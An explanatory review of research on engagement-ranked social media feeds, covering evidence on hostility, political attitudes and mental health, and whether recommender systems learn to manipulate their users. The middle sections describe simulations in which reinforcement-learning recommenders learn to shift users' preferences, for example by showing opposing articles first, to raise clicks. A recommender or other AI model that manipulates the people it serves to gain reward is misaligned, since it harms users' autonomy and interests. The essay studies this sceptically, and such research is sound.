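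When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones shown, users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations). For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the ranked feed, so it succeeded on the company's measure even though it showed users political tweets they wanted less. For other tweets, users rated the ranked feed about the same as the chronological feed or a little higher.

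In an exploratory analysis, Milli and her co-authors re-sorted each user's roughly twenty tweets by how much the user wanted to see them and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan. But almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed can therefore please its users more without reducing the hostility they see toward the other side. Because the analysis used only twenty tweets per user, half of them already selected for engagement, it can't show what a platform could do with all the posts available to it.

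The audit covered one fortnight on one platform, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Other evidence is consistent with its findings. When Guess and colleagues replaced Facebook's ranked feed with a chronological one, people saw less uncivil content. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that on X in 2023, posts from political activists appeared 27% more often in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and posts from news organisations 58% less often. The best-supported claim about the harms of engagement ranking is that it exposes people to more hostile content, but the support is limited to these platforms and to comparisons with a chronological feed.

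It is less certain how ranking exposes people to more hostility. In an exploratory analysis of X in 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones. If that holds generally, a ranking could show people more hostility simply because it shows them more politics. That would not explain why the ranking in Milli's audit selected much angrier political tweets.

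*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares people's feeds with what they say they care about. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 active users of X, matched to the American population on ethnicity, gender and party. They used each participant's answers to rank 19 basic values, such as tradition, security and caring, by their importance to that person. A language model identified the values expressed in posts from the accounts participants followed, and the researchers estimated which values made the ranking algorithm more likely to pick a post for the "For You" feed.

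A rank correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The values in posts from followed accounts had a correlation of 0.30 with users' own values, a moderate match that did not differ between the parties. The values that the ranking amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own, so posts at odds with a person's values were somewhat more likely to be promoted. This second correlation differed between the parties, as did what users replied to.

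| Match with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and his co-authors suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People like and repost what they agree with, but they reply to argue as well, and X gave a predicted reply far more weight than a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with posts about tradition would then see more of them. The idea is plausible but rests on little data. The researchers had value labels for 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only 6.8% of engagement was replies, or about 65. They say the mechanism still needs a causal test. In a replication, the correlation was again clearly negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans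 (0.04). The claim that X works against its users' values is therefore well supported only for Democrats.

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's own account of the research, reported that disagreement makes users more likely to engage with a post than agreement does. The paper's figures show the opposite for likes and reposts, which make up most of the engagement. A mismatch in values also does not mean that people are dissatisfied. When Epstein and his co-authors asked participants which values they thought the feed amplified, the answers matched participants' own values slightly for Democrats (0.03) and somewhat more for Republicans (0.16).

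### Whether feeds change political attitudes

The Meta experiments seemed to suggest that seeing hostile posts might not change people's opinions. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) thought those experiments had changed too much at once, so in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* they targeted a single kind of post. They used a language model to check each political post for eight features, including partisan hostility, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. They counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

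Piccardi and colleagues ran the experiment on X in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans. For three days, a browser extension only recorded their feeds. For the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of one group, so that they saw 91% fewer, and added hostile posts to the feeds of another, so that they saw 23% more. Each group had its own control group. Participants rated the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Ratings rose by 2.1 points among people who saw fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.5 points among those who saw more.

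Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. But two separate experiments producing opposite effects of similar size are more convincing than either would be alone. The researchers measured attitudes the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. They also excluded about a quarter of the people they screened because their feeds contained hardly any politics, and the effect on those people would presumably be smaller.

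Stray, Baker and their co-authors ran a longer test, from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group, which kept the platforms' own rankings, or to one of five new rankings. A browser extension applied each new ranking to Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. Two of the new rankings promoted posts and comments with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third showed posts that went against stereotypes of the parties, a fourth favoured political posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value, and the fifth added news from 95 credible sources.

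Across all five rankings, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. By the bell-curve comparison used above, a randomly chosen participant with an altered feed would be less polarised than a randomly chosen control about 51 times in 100. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they rated their own party lower. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the change equals about two and a half years of growth. This doesn't show that social media caused the growth or that a new ranking would undo it.

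The researchers found significant effects on three of the ten outcomes they had planned to examine: polarisation, time spent on the platforms and users' experience. People with altered feeds spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Those two rankings replaced posts from people and pages that users had chosen to follow. The altered feeds had no significant effect on empathy for the other party or on support for partisan violence. Responses fell from 16,823 in the first survey to 3,739 in the last, although the people who dropped out didn't differ detectably from those who stayed.

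In both experiments, researchers replaced a platform's ranking with one they had designed to reduce hostility. The results are good evidence that the content of a feed can change how people feel about their opponents. They don't show that the platform's own ranking made people more hostile, since a chronological feed might have contained just as much hostile content. This evidence is enough for someone who argues that platforms have a duty to reduce polarisation, but not for someone who argues that engagement ranking caused it.

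Gauthier and his co-authors tested the second directly. X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so the researchers didn't need the company's help. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users to one feed or the other, and 4,965 of them completed the study after about seven weeks. About three quarters had been using the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the separate effects of switching the ranking on and off.

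Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed, and 41% had a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33%. Among people who had used the ranked feed, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people supported.

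Gauthier and colleagues think the difference comes from the accounts people follow. Users who were new to the ranking began to follow conservative activists whose posts it showed them. After the experiment, these users' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People who turn the ranking off still follow the accounts it led them to, so they continue to see much of the same material. If this happened on Facebook and Instagram too, the 2020 study could have found no effect even though the ranking had influenced participants years before.

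This affects how strong the Meta evidence is, but the new result also has limits. It comes from 1,206 people who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed. They were older and more educated than the others, and although the effect remained after adjusting for such differences, they may have differed in ways nobody measured. Researchers could directly check only some participants' compliance with their assigned feed. The change in opinion also seemed to occur mostly among Republicans and independents. No comparable experiment has switched the ranking on for users of another platform.

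A shift towards conservative opinions isn't a harm in itself, and neither is a shift towards liberal ones. It matters to the power objection because a private company's ranking, which nobody voted for, influenced public opinion. It fits less well with the idea that an owner imposed his politics, since Gauthier and his co-authors cite earlier research showing that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company.

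The evidence on political attitudes is therefore mixed. Two experiments compared a platform's own ranking with a chronological feed, and neither detected an effect on affective polarisation. In two others, purpose-built rankings reduced it slightly. Only one experiment has found an effect on opinions about policy, and it covered one platform during one summer. Experiments in which people stop using a platform altogether do not isolate the effect of ranking. Leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation, but it also removed friends, news and advertisements.

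### Mood and mental health

Feeds can affect people's mood while they read. Piccardi and his co-authors surveyed participants within their feeds and found that people who saw fewer hostile posts were 5.1 points less angry and 3.7 points less sad on a 100-point scale. Anger and sadness rose by similar amounts among people who saw more of them. At the end of the experiment, there was no significant difference in how participants said they had felt over the week. In the Twitter audit, the ranked tweets left readers angrier, sadder and more anxious than the chronological ones, but also happier, by 0.12 standard deviations. Milli and her co-authors had correctly predicted that a ranking built to bring users back would leave them happier, but had wrongly predicted that it would also leave them calmer.

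None of these experiments has shown a lasting effect on mental health. The five rankings that Stray, Baker and their co-authors tested had no significant effect on well-being over six months, and switching X's ranking on or off did not change people's satisfaction with their lives.

These results are weak evidence about the harms that worry parents and legislators most. The participants were adults, and those in the X experiment were about 50 on average. The altered feeds differed mostly in their political content, so the experiments didn't test a ranking that shows a teenager more and more videos about dieting or self-harm. A general question about life satisfaction may also miss lost sleep or an eating disorder. Studies that link heavier use of social media to lower well-being don't settle the question, because they can't separate the effects of the ranking from those of the rest of the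 app. Shah made the same complaint about the evidence that Vendrov and Nixon had cited. Raji and Dobbe's example of screen addiction among the young may be right, but none of this research tests it. The claim that ranking damages mental health is the least tested of the common accusations, but it hasn't been refuted.

### What experiments on individuals can miss

All of these experiments compare some people on a platform with others on the same platform. That design works well for a medicine, because one patient's pill doesn't affect another patient. But a feed is made of other people's posts, so changing the ranking for everyone could change what people write, and therefore what they read.

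A simple model shows what this does to a measurement. Suppose a person's hostility towards political opponents is

hostility = base + d × (1 if this person's feed is ranked, otherwise 0) + s × (share of all users with ranked feeds)

Let d be the direct effect of a person's own feed, and s the effect that reaches them through everyone else's behaviour. An experiment on a few thousand people leaves the share of users with ranked feeds almost unchanged. Both groups are exposed to that same share, so s cancels when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's, and they measure only d. Introducing ranking for the whole platform would change hostility by d + s. The numbers below are invented and are in degrees on the 100-point scale.

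| Direct effect (d) | Effect through other people (s) | What the experiment measures | Effect of ranking everyone's feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

In the first row, ranking causes harm but even a perfect experiment detects no effect. This could happen if politicians and publishers learn to write angrier posts, which then reach people whichever feed they use. After Facebook's 2018 change, political parties told the company that they had changed their posts in this way. An experiment that changed the feeds of a few thousand volunteers would not lead any party to do so. The last row shows that the indirect effect could also be beneficial, for example if authors stop writing spam because the ranking buries it.

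Averages can also hide rare harms. Suppose ranking makes one per cent of users 20 degrees colder towards the other party and doesn't affect anyone else. On a platform with a billion users, that would be ten million people. But the average would change by only 0.2 degrees, far too little to detect in an experiment like the one on hostile posts, whose estimates were uncertain by about two degrees in either direction. Looking at the affected people separately wouldn't help much, because one per cent of the experiment's 1,256 participants is about 13 people.

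Stray, Baker and their co-authors expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation more than they measured if a platform adopted them. They reason that less polarised people like and share posts that are less polarising, that well-known authors would have a reason to write more constructively, and that the extension couldn't reach mobile phones, where most people use social media. These are good reasons, but the larger effect is still a prediction. In MusicLab, identical settings produced different hit songs, which suggests that collective outcomes can be hard to predict even when researchers understand how each person behaves.

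Claims of harm need the same caution. Trivedi and colleagues cite the Twitter audit as evidence that engagement ranking produces polarisation. The audit measured how readers felt immediately after individual tweets, and the paper reporting it states that it is unclear whether ranking has lasting effects on attitudes. Trivedi and colleagues may still be right, because these experiments leave out how people adapt to one another, but evidence for an effect the experiments couldn't have detected has to come from elsewhere.

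The most direct evidence would come from changing the ranking for whole towns or countries and comparing them, and only a platform could do that. Simulation is a more practical substitute. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a minimal platform where language models, each playing a different person, could post, repost and follow one another. The platform had no engagement-prediction model like those that sort real feeds, but three familiar problems still appeared: the simulated users clustered with others who shared their politics, a small elite received most of the attention, and the politically extreme had disproportionate influence. The researchers then tested six proposed remedies, including promoting posts that appeal across political divides and hiding counts of likes and reposts.

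If real platforms work like the simulated one, removing engagement ranking wouldn't remove these problems, because reposting and following are enough to produce them. That would weaken both the alignment framing and the power objection, since neither a better objective nor a different owner would change how people choose whom to follow. Ranking could still make the problems worse, but a simulation without ranking can't measure how much.

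It is also uncertain how far language models imitate people in a crowd. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which has a co-author at Meta, describes a simulation in which 13,835 language-model agents read real posts from X. Three ways of showing the agents more verified news all increased their engagement with it, and moving news to prominent positions worked best. The researchers compared one method, adding news to the feed, with an experiment on people and found effects in the same direction and of similar size for the amount of news added. This gives some support to using such simulations to predict what people will click on, but the comparison didn't test whether simulated users form factions for the same reasons that people do.

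## Whether recommenders learn to change their users

A ranking can change people even if nothing in the software favours the change. In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell goes further and argues that an algorithm rewarded for clicks will learn to modify its users' preferences to make them more predictable, because a platform can more easily find things that predictable people will click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. If he is right, feeds already gain reward by altering the world, including the people in it, which is a crude version of what safety researchers fear from superhuman agents. The analogy objection would then be much weaker.

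A recommender can get more clicks from a more predictable user. If Ana clicks on half of all political posts and half of all sport posts, while Ben clicks on 90% of the political posts and 10% of the sport, each will click on half the posts in an even mix. Showing only politics raises Ben's average to 0.9 clicks per post, but Ana's stays at 0.5 whatever the mix. Someone who reliably ignores everything is also predictable but provides no clicks, so Russell's claim is really that recommenders make users easier to please.

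### A two-step example

Suppose a recommender can show a user item X or item Y. Item X earns 0.3 clicks on average now and raises the average at the next step to 0.6. Item Y earns 0.4 at both steps. A bandit picks Y, because it compares only 0.3 with 0.4. A learner that multiplies the second step by a weight g picks X when

0.3 + 0.6g > 0.4 + 0.4g,

that is, when g is above 0.5. At g = 0.9, for instance, X is worth 0.84 and Y 0.76.

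Both learners maximise clicks, but a system produces the behaviour Russell describes only if it also gives later clicks enough weight. Most of the ranking systems he was writing about scored each post by the user's predicted reaction to it, which amounts to setting g at or near zero.

The example also assumes that the learner already has the figure of 0.6. To estimate it, the learner needs records of users who saw X and of what they did next. If earlier versions of the recommender always picked Y, those records don't exist, and somebody has to let the system explore by sometimes showing X. The records can also be misleading. If an earlier version showed X mainly to people who were already becoming more interested in that sort of item, their later clicks would have risen anyway.

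The effect in the example is also very large. By the usual statistical standards, a comparison needs about 100 users per item to tell a click rate of 0.6 from one of 0.4, but about 38,000 to tell 0.41 from 0.40. Big platforms have enough users for that, but they also have millions of items, which may affect different people differently. And if X raised later click rates by only 0.01, the learner would need more than ten later steps to make up for the 0.1 clicks it lost at the start. For algorithms as crude as those Russell describes, any gain from changing users would probably be too small to distinguish from noise, and better matching would be the easier way to get clicks, since showing people what they already like works immediately. This argument is weaker against a system that optimizes over a long horizon and has a lot of data.

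### Incentives that training can reveal

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when a learning system will exploit its influence on its own future data. A news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better, or by ending up with users who are easier to predict, either because their interests have changed or because the less predictable users have left.

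They distinguish between present, revealed and pursued incentives. An incentive is present if changing users would raise the score, revealed if the training method would learn to exploit it given enough data and capacity, and pursued if the system actually exploits it. In the two-step example, the bandit's incentive to show X is present but not revealed.

To find out which methods reveal such incentives, the researchers built simple tests. In one, a program chooses each round to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's by 1, so a program that always cooperates earns 0 a round and one that always defects earns −0.5. The researchers gave later rewards no weight, so the program should have defected, and under ordinary training it did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the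 worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often cooperated even though the reward was unchanged, because selection favoured learners whose earlier cooperation had raised their current scores.

Short horizons may not be enough to ensure safety, because Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, can fail the test even without selection between learners. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time, even though later rewards had no weight. It usually repeated its previous action, so cooperation tended to coincide with the bonus from having cooperated before, and the method credited that bonus to the current choice. A feed whose model can't tell users apart well could make a similar error, crediting lurid serials in general with clicks from people already hooked by earlier ones.

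Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that each article a user saw increased the user's interest in its topic, and that users who disliked their recommendations came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the audience usually shrank to a single type of user. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. The researchers also rotated learners among copies of the environment so that none would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. They stress that the simulated users change "by construction", so the result is about how training affects the size and speed of the change, not whether real readers change.

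When platforms run A/B tests for weeks and keep the version that brings the most people back, the process is a little like population-based training. Even if each version optimises only one step ahead, this selection could favour one that happens to form habits. But engineers choose among only a handful of versions, which is a much weaker search than the one in the simulation.

### Tampering with simulated users

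Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give a more exact definition of what Russell fears. They compare a recommender with the same one trained in a world where recommendations have no effect on what users want. If the two would ever choose different items, the real recommender exploits what they call user tampering. This definition excludes changes that a recommender causes but doesn't exploit.

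They tried this on five simulated users. Each user received 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The researchers assumed that articles from the opposing side would make users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%. They cited studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

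They then trained a recommender by Q-learning. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify their politics. In the next quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on, and in the second half it showed left-wing ones, which they now clicked on more. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed the centrist user centrist articles. The same stages appeared with users who weren't part of its training.

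The assumed effect has to be strong for showing right-wing articles to increase total clicks. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average from the strongly left-wing user, a rate of 0.4. If eight of the 30 are right-wing articles, which get 0.8 clicks in total, the other 22 have to get more than 11.2. That requires a click rate above about 0.51, so seeing eight unwelcome articles would have to make this user over a quarter more likely to click on a left-wing one. None of the experiments on real users of Facebook and X measured this quantity, but the effects they found on attitudes were small.

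A crude rule that recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best got about as many clicks as the trained recommender. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy even though a less harmful one got about as many clicks. The result also suggests that a company could avoid the polarising strategy without losing many clicks. They concede that their simulation is highly abstract, and they used a basic form of Q-learning that is certain to find the best strategy in a problem this small. The versions needed for large platforms don't have that guarantee.

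Q-learning found a three-stage strategy by repeating what had earned clicks over many sessions, which is how Rohin Shah thought most reinforcement learning worked. Q-learning does not reason about people or simulate the future, so a recommender could learn to change its users without being the kind of planner that safety researchers worry about most.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) tested Russell's hypothesis on simulated users. These users chose more randomly with some preferences than with others, so a recommender could gain by shifting them towards preferences that made their choices more predictable. The researchers compared a short-horizon recommender with a long-horizon one. They also trained a long-horizon version that lost reward if its choices served users badly, judged by either their initial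 preferences or the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by users' initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its users' choices had no value to them when judged by their initial preferences. The short-horizon recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less far. The penalty largely solved the problem but reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%. The paper calls this loss slight, but it would not be slight for a platform that depends on advertising.

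The most practical part of the work is a way to estimate such changes before releasing a recommender. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, then used it to predict how preferences would develop under a new recommender. The estimates correctly ranked the long-horizon recommenders with and without the penalty, but they overstated the safety of the one without it, giving it a combined score of 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. A company could apply the method to its own logs, but it would need an accurate account of how people's choices follow from their preferences.

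The researchers chose a setting in which a long-horizon learner would act on its incentive to manipulate users, and they write that the extent of such manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured". That is a considerable retreat from *Human Compatible*, which presents the behaviour as already happening. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, was less careful in publicising the study. It announced that the study had "revealed that certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences", although the recommenders studied had never served a real person.

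### Changes that nobody planned

A recommender can change its users even if it learns nothing at all. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's tastes and each item as arrows, and measure how much the user likes an item by the cosine of the angle between them. Each time the user consumes an item they like, their arrow turns towards it. If they dislike the item, the arrow turns away. When a platform shows the same item again and again, the angle shrinks according to

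tan(angle after t showings) = tan(starting angle) ÷ (1 + η)ᵗ,

where η sets how impressionable the user is. Take η = 0.1 and a starting angle of 60 degrees, which gives a liking of 0.5. After ten showings the angle is about 34 degrees and the liking 0.83. After thirty the angle is under 6 degrees and the liking is above 0.99.

The recommender in that example learned nothing, and the item wasn't even a good match at the start. The model leaves out boredom, which Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge can work in the opposite direction, so real tastes would probably not converge like this. They also show that a platform with a varied enough catalogue could choose a mix of items that keeps a user's tastes roughly where they started. Removing the incentive to change users is therefore not enough, and a company that wanted to avoid changing them would have to aim for such a mix.

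Creators also adapt to the ranking, and some of them do set out to change viewers' opinions. The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019) follows Caleb Cain, a young man who watched far-right videos on YouTube for several years. Soon after YouTube switched to watch time in 2012, it let all creators earn money from advertisements. Far-right creators were well placed to benefit because many already made long video essays. Around 2018, YouTube began recommending left-wing videos to Cain that imitated the style of the right-wing ones, and these helped change his mind again. Natalie Wynn, who made some of them, told the newspaper that one of her goals was to take the excitement out of far-right politics.

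Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition helps to separate these cases.

| Where the change comes from | Would the recommender choose differently if it couldn't affect what users want? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by the recommender | Yes | Showing opposing articles first to make later ones more popular |
| By-product of ranking | No | Repeating an item until the user's tastes move towards it |
| Creators adapting to the ranking | No | Making longer videos because watch time counts |

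Any of these kinds of change could be harmful, but only the kind in the top row supports comparing a recommender to an agent that manipulates people to reach its goal. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) find mixed evidence for the first three ideas and propose feedback loops as the better concept. A feedback loop exists whenever people's behaviour affects the ranking and the ranking affects their behaviour, so it can occur in all three rows.

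### What YouTube and Facebook built

The best-documented long-horizon recommender is YouTube's. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to choose among millions of videos. The model added up reward over 4 to 10 hours, so it could account for what someone watched later the same evening but not for whether they returned the next month. It was one of many models that proposed videos, which a separate model then ranked. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it the cleanest public case of such a method in a large working system, but also notes that it didn't run the whole recommender.

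The model learned mainly from records of what earlier recommenders had shown. Because a new version would choose differently, the engineers gave each recorded choice more weight the more likely the new version was to make it. To keep the estimates stable, they ignored how the new version's later recommendations would also differ. The model therefore credited a video with whatever people had watched after it under older recommenders. It could learn that the first episode of a serial tends to begin a long evening of viewing, but it couldn't immediately learn the value of a three-stage strategy that no earlier recommender had carried out. Repeated retraining might build such a strategy one stage at a time, provided each stage left enough evidence in the records.

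Exploration was limited too. YouTube's engineers sampled from the model's own likely choices rather than recommending videos purely at random, which would probably have produced inappropriate ones. Training on data from this sampling raised watch time by 0.07%. A later change, which accounted for people seeing several recommendations at once, raised it by 0.85%. In each test the old and new versions used the same reward, so the published results don't show what the longer horizon contributed.

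In a 2019 talk reported by The New York Times, Minmin Chen, the paper's lead author, called the system YouTube's most successful launch in two years and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". This is the nearest thing to an admission that a platform planned to change its users, but "state" is a technical term in reinforcement learning. In the paper it means the model's running summary of a user's interests, which changes whenever the user watches something new. A YouTube spokesman disputed how successful the launch had been and said its purpose was to reduce the system's bias towards popular videos. The paper supports his account of the purpose, since correcting for the older recommenders' choices nearly tripled the share of proposals from outside the most frequently proposed videos. That purpose is compatible with Chen's remark about leading users, because a recommender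 that suggests less familiar videos may also give people new interests.

Facebook's published use of reinforcement learning was narrower. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the company's platform for such systems, which engineers used for streaming video and push notifications. The notification system chose whether to send or drop each notification. In an A/B test, it initially performed as well as the existing system, then outperformed it as it retrained daily on the results of its own decisions. It had the feedback on its own actions that the two-step example requires, but it could not choose which political articles or videos to show. Optimizing over a long horizon may even have helped users, because Facebook had found that extra notifications eventually reduced engagement.

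Gauci and colleagues also built a tool to check whether a problem needed reinforcement learning. It looks for a feature of the situation that the system's actions change and that predicts reward. If there is none, engineers can treat the problem as a bandit. The check could also help auditors, because a recommender can gain reward by changing users only if such a feature exists. But finding one wouldn't prove manipulation, because the number of notifications someone has already received today could pass the check without any change in what they want.

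### Generative and language-model recommenders

Many recent recommenders use reinforcement learning, but often only to predict the next item. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, describe the usual method for generative recommenders, which produce a code for the next item much as a language model produces the next word. The model generates several candidates, 16 in their experiments, and gets a reward if one matches the item the user chose next. The reward does not depend on what the user will want later. Companies have used reinforcement learning or closely related methods to train such models for Taobao, JD, Pinterest and Kuaishou, among others.

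As an unintended side effect, this training also penalises plausible candidates merely because the user chose something else, which makes them less likely to appear for similar users. In tests on Amazon reviews of office products, the user's next item was among the top 500 candidates in 47.7% of cases, down from 52.8%. If a platform didn't correct for this, some users would miss things they would have chosen, though the recommender gains nothing from their tastes changing.

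*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a recommender trained on the reward from a whole session. It learns only from old records, so its developers correct for differences between the recorded choices and those a new version would make. They experimented with correcting for several choices in a row, whereas YouTube's engineers corrected only for the current one. This brings the recommender closer to a learner that could value a sequence of recommendations, but it still can't try things on live users.

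Cost and risk also discourage companies from using reinforcement learning. *RecoMind* (2025), which trains recommenders to improve satisfaction within a session, calls the move from ordinary prediction to reinforcement learning "costly, risky, and resource-intensive". Its method starts from the existing model and keeps the new one close to it. This makes the new model less likely to learn an unfamiliar strategy, but it also preserves whatever effects the existing model has on users.

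Platforms that want long-term results have found simpler ways to pursue them. According to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), Pinterest finds it hard to optimise directly for return visits, because they are rare, delayed and only partly due to earlier recommendations. Its engineers instead identify and reward behaviour early in a session that predicts later returns. They have deployed the method in Pinterest's home feed, search and notifications. When training its language-model ranker, described in *GenRec* (2026), Netflix gives more weight to viewing that other models associate with long-term satisfaction. Its engineers preferred this to full reinforcement learning because it is simpler, more stable and cheaper.

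Both methods could indirectly favour recommendations that change users, although neither searches for a sequence of recommendations that would do so. If a habit-forming programme brings people back, the signals that predict their return will gain weight, and the system will recommend similar programmes more often. People choose those signals and can inspect them, so the problem is easier to find than one hidden in a learned strategy.

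*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) continues work on longer horizons by trying to give a streaming service's recommendations credit for what users do days later. A language model identifies which later events a recommendation seems to explain, and the reward is the number of those events. The researchers have tested this only by replaying old records. In a separate test on sessions of up to 30 recommendations, one version of their method kept sessions going to the limit, compared with about eight recommendations under the standard method. The average reward per recommendation fell from 0.467 to 0.442, but the longer sessions would still score higher in a system that counts total reward.

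### Evidence from real users

Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X is good evidence that ranking changes real users. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists and moved to the right on some issues. But X ranked posts by predicted reactions, and nobody has shown that its software favoured those accounts because following them would make people easier to please later. The simpler explanation is that these changes were a by-product of ranking. That is also the simpler explanation for the angry political tweets that Milli and colleagues found in Twitter's ranked feed.

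A direct test would randomly assign users to a short-horizon or a long-horizon recommender with the same catalogue and engagement measure. After some months, researchers would show both groups the same neutral selection and ask what they wanted to see, because clicks within each feed would reflect both people's tastes and what the feed offered. They would also have to check whether the long-horizon system gave up clicks early and recovered them later from the people it had changed. Without this check, a large difference between the groups could be a by-product rather than an effect the system had learned to produce.

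None of the published work on these deployed systems reports such a test. Russell's claim is wrong as a general account of click-maximising algorithms, since many cannot gain from later changes in their users. It is plausible for long-horizon learners, which have learned to change their users in simulations, but unproven for any system that real people use. The platforms hold the records and control the rankings, so outsiders can't easily test the claim. In 2019 YouTube officials told The New York Times that, according to internal tests, people who watched one extreme video then received more moderate recommendations on average, but the officials declined to share the data.

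## Whether platforms lack the methods or the incentive to change

Platforms publish few of their own tests, but leaked documents and court cases have shown what Facebook did with some of its results. This evidence can be used to check a prediction from a 2019 essay, in which Vendrov and Nixon called aligned recommenders "inevitable" and expected companies to adopt them once somebody had shown that they were practical and profitable. The discussion below the essay included a bolder claim, that most companies would adopt a well-validated measure of user value even if it somewhat reduced growth or revenue. People who raise the power objection expect a company to use such a measure only where it doesn't reduce engagement, because the owner profits from engagement and also chooses the objective.

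| What a better feed does to engagement | Vendrov and Nixon's prediction | The power objection's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Raises it within weeks | Adoption | Adoption |
| Lowers it at first, then raises it after a year or two | Adoption once somebody has shown the later gain | Adoption only if the people in charge are willing to wait |
| Lowers it for good | Adoption if the loss is small | Rejection, or a version too weak to cost anything |

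### Facebook after the warnings

Facebook learned within a year that its 2018 interaction formula favoured divisive posts. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official about a BuzzFeed list of things white people say. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while news videos and articles on self-care had trouble spreading. Peretti wasn't a neutral witness, because his business depended on traffic from Facebook, but Hagey and Horwitz report that a team of Facebook data scientists cited his complaint when they warned in a memo of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. Political parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement.

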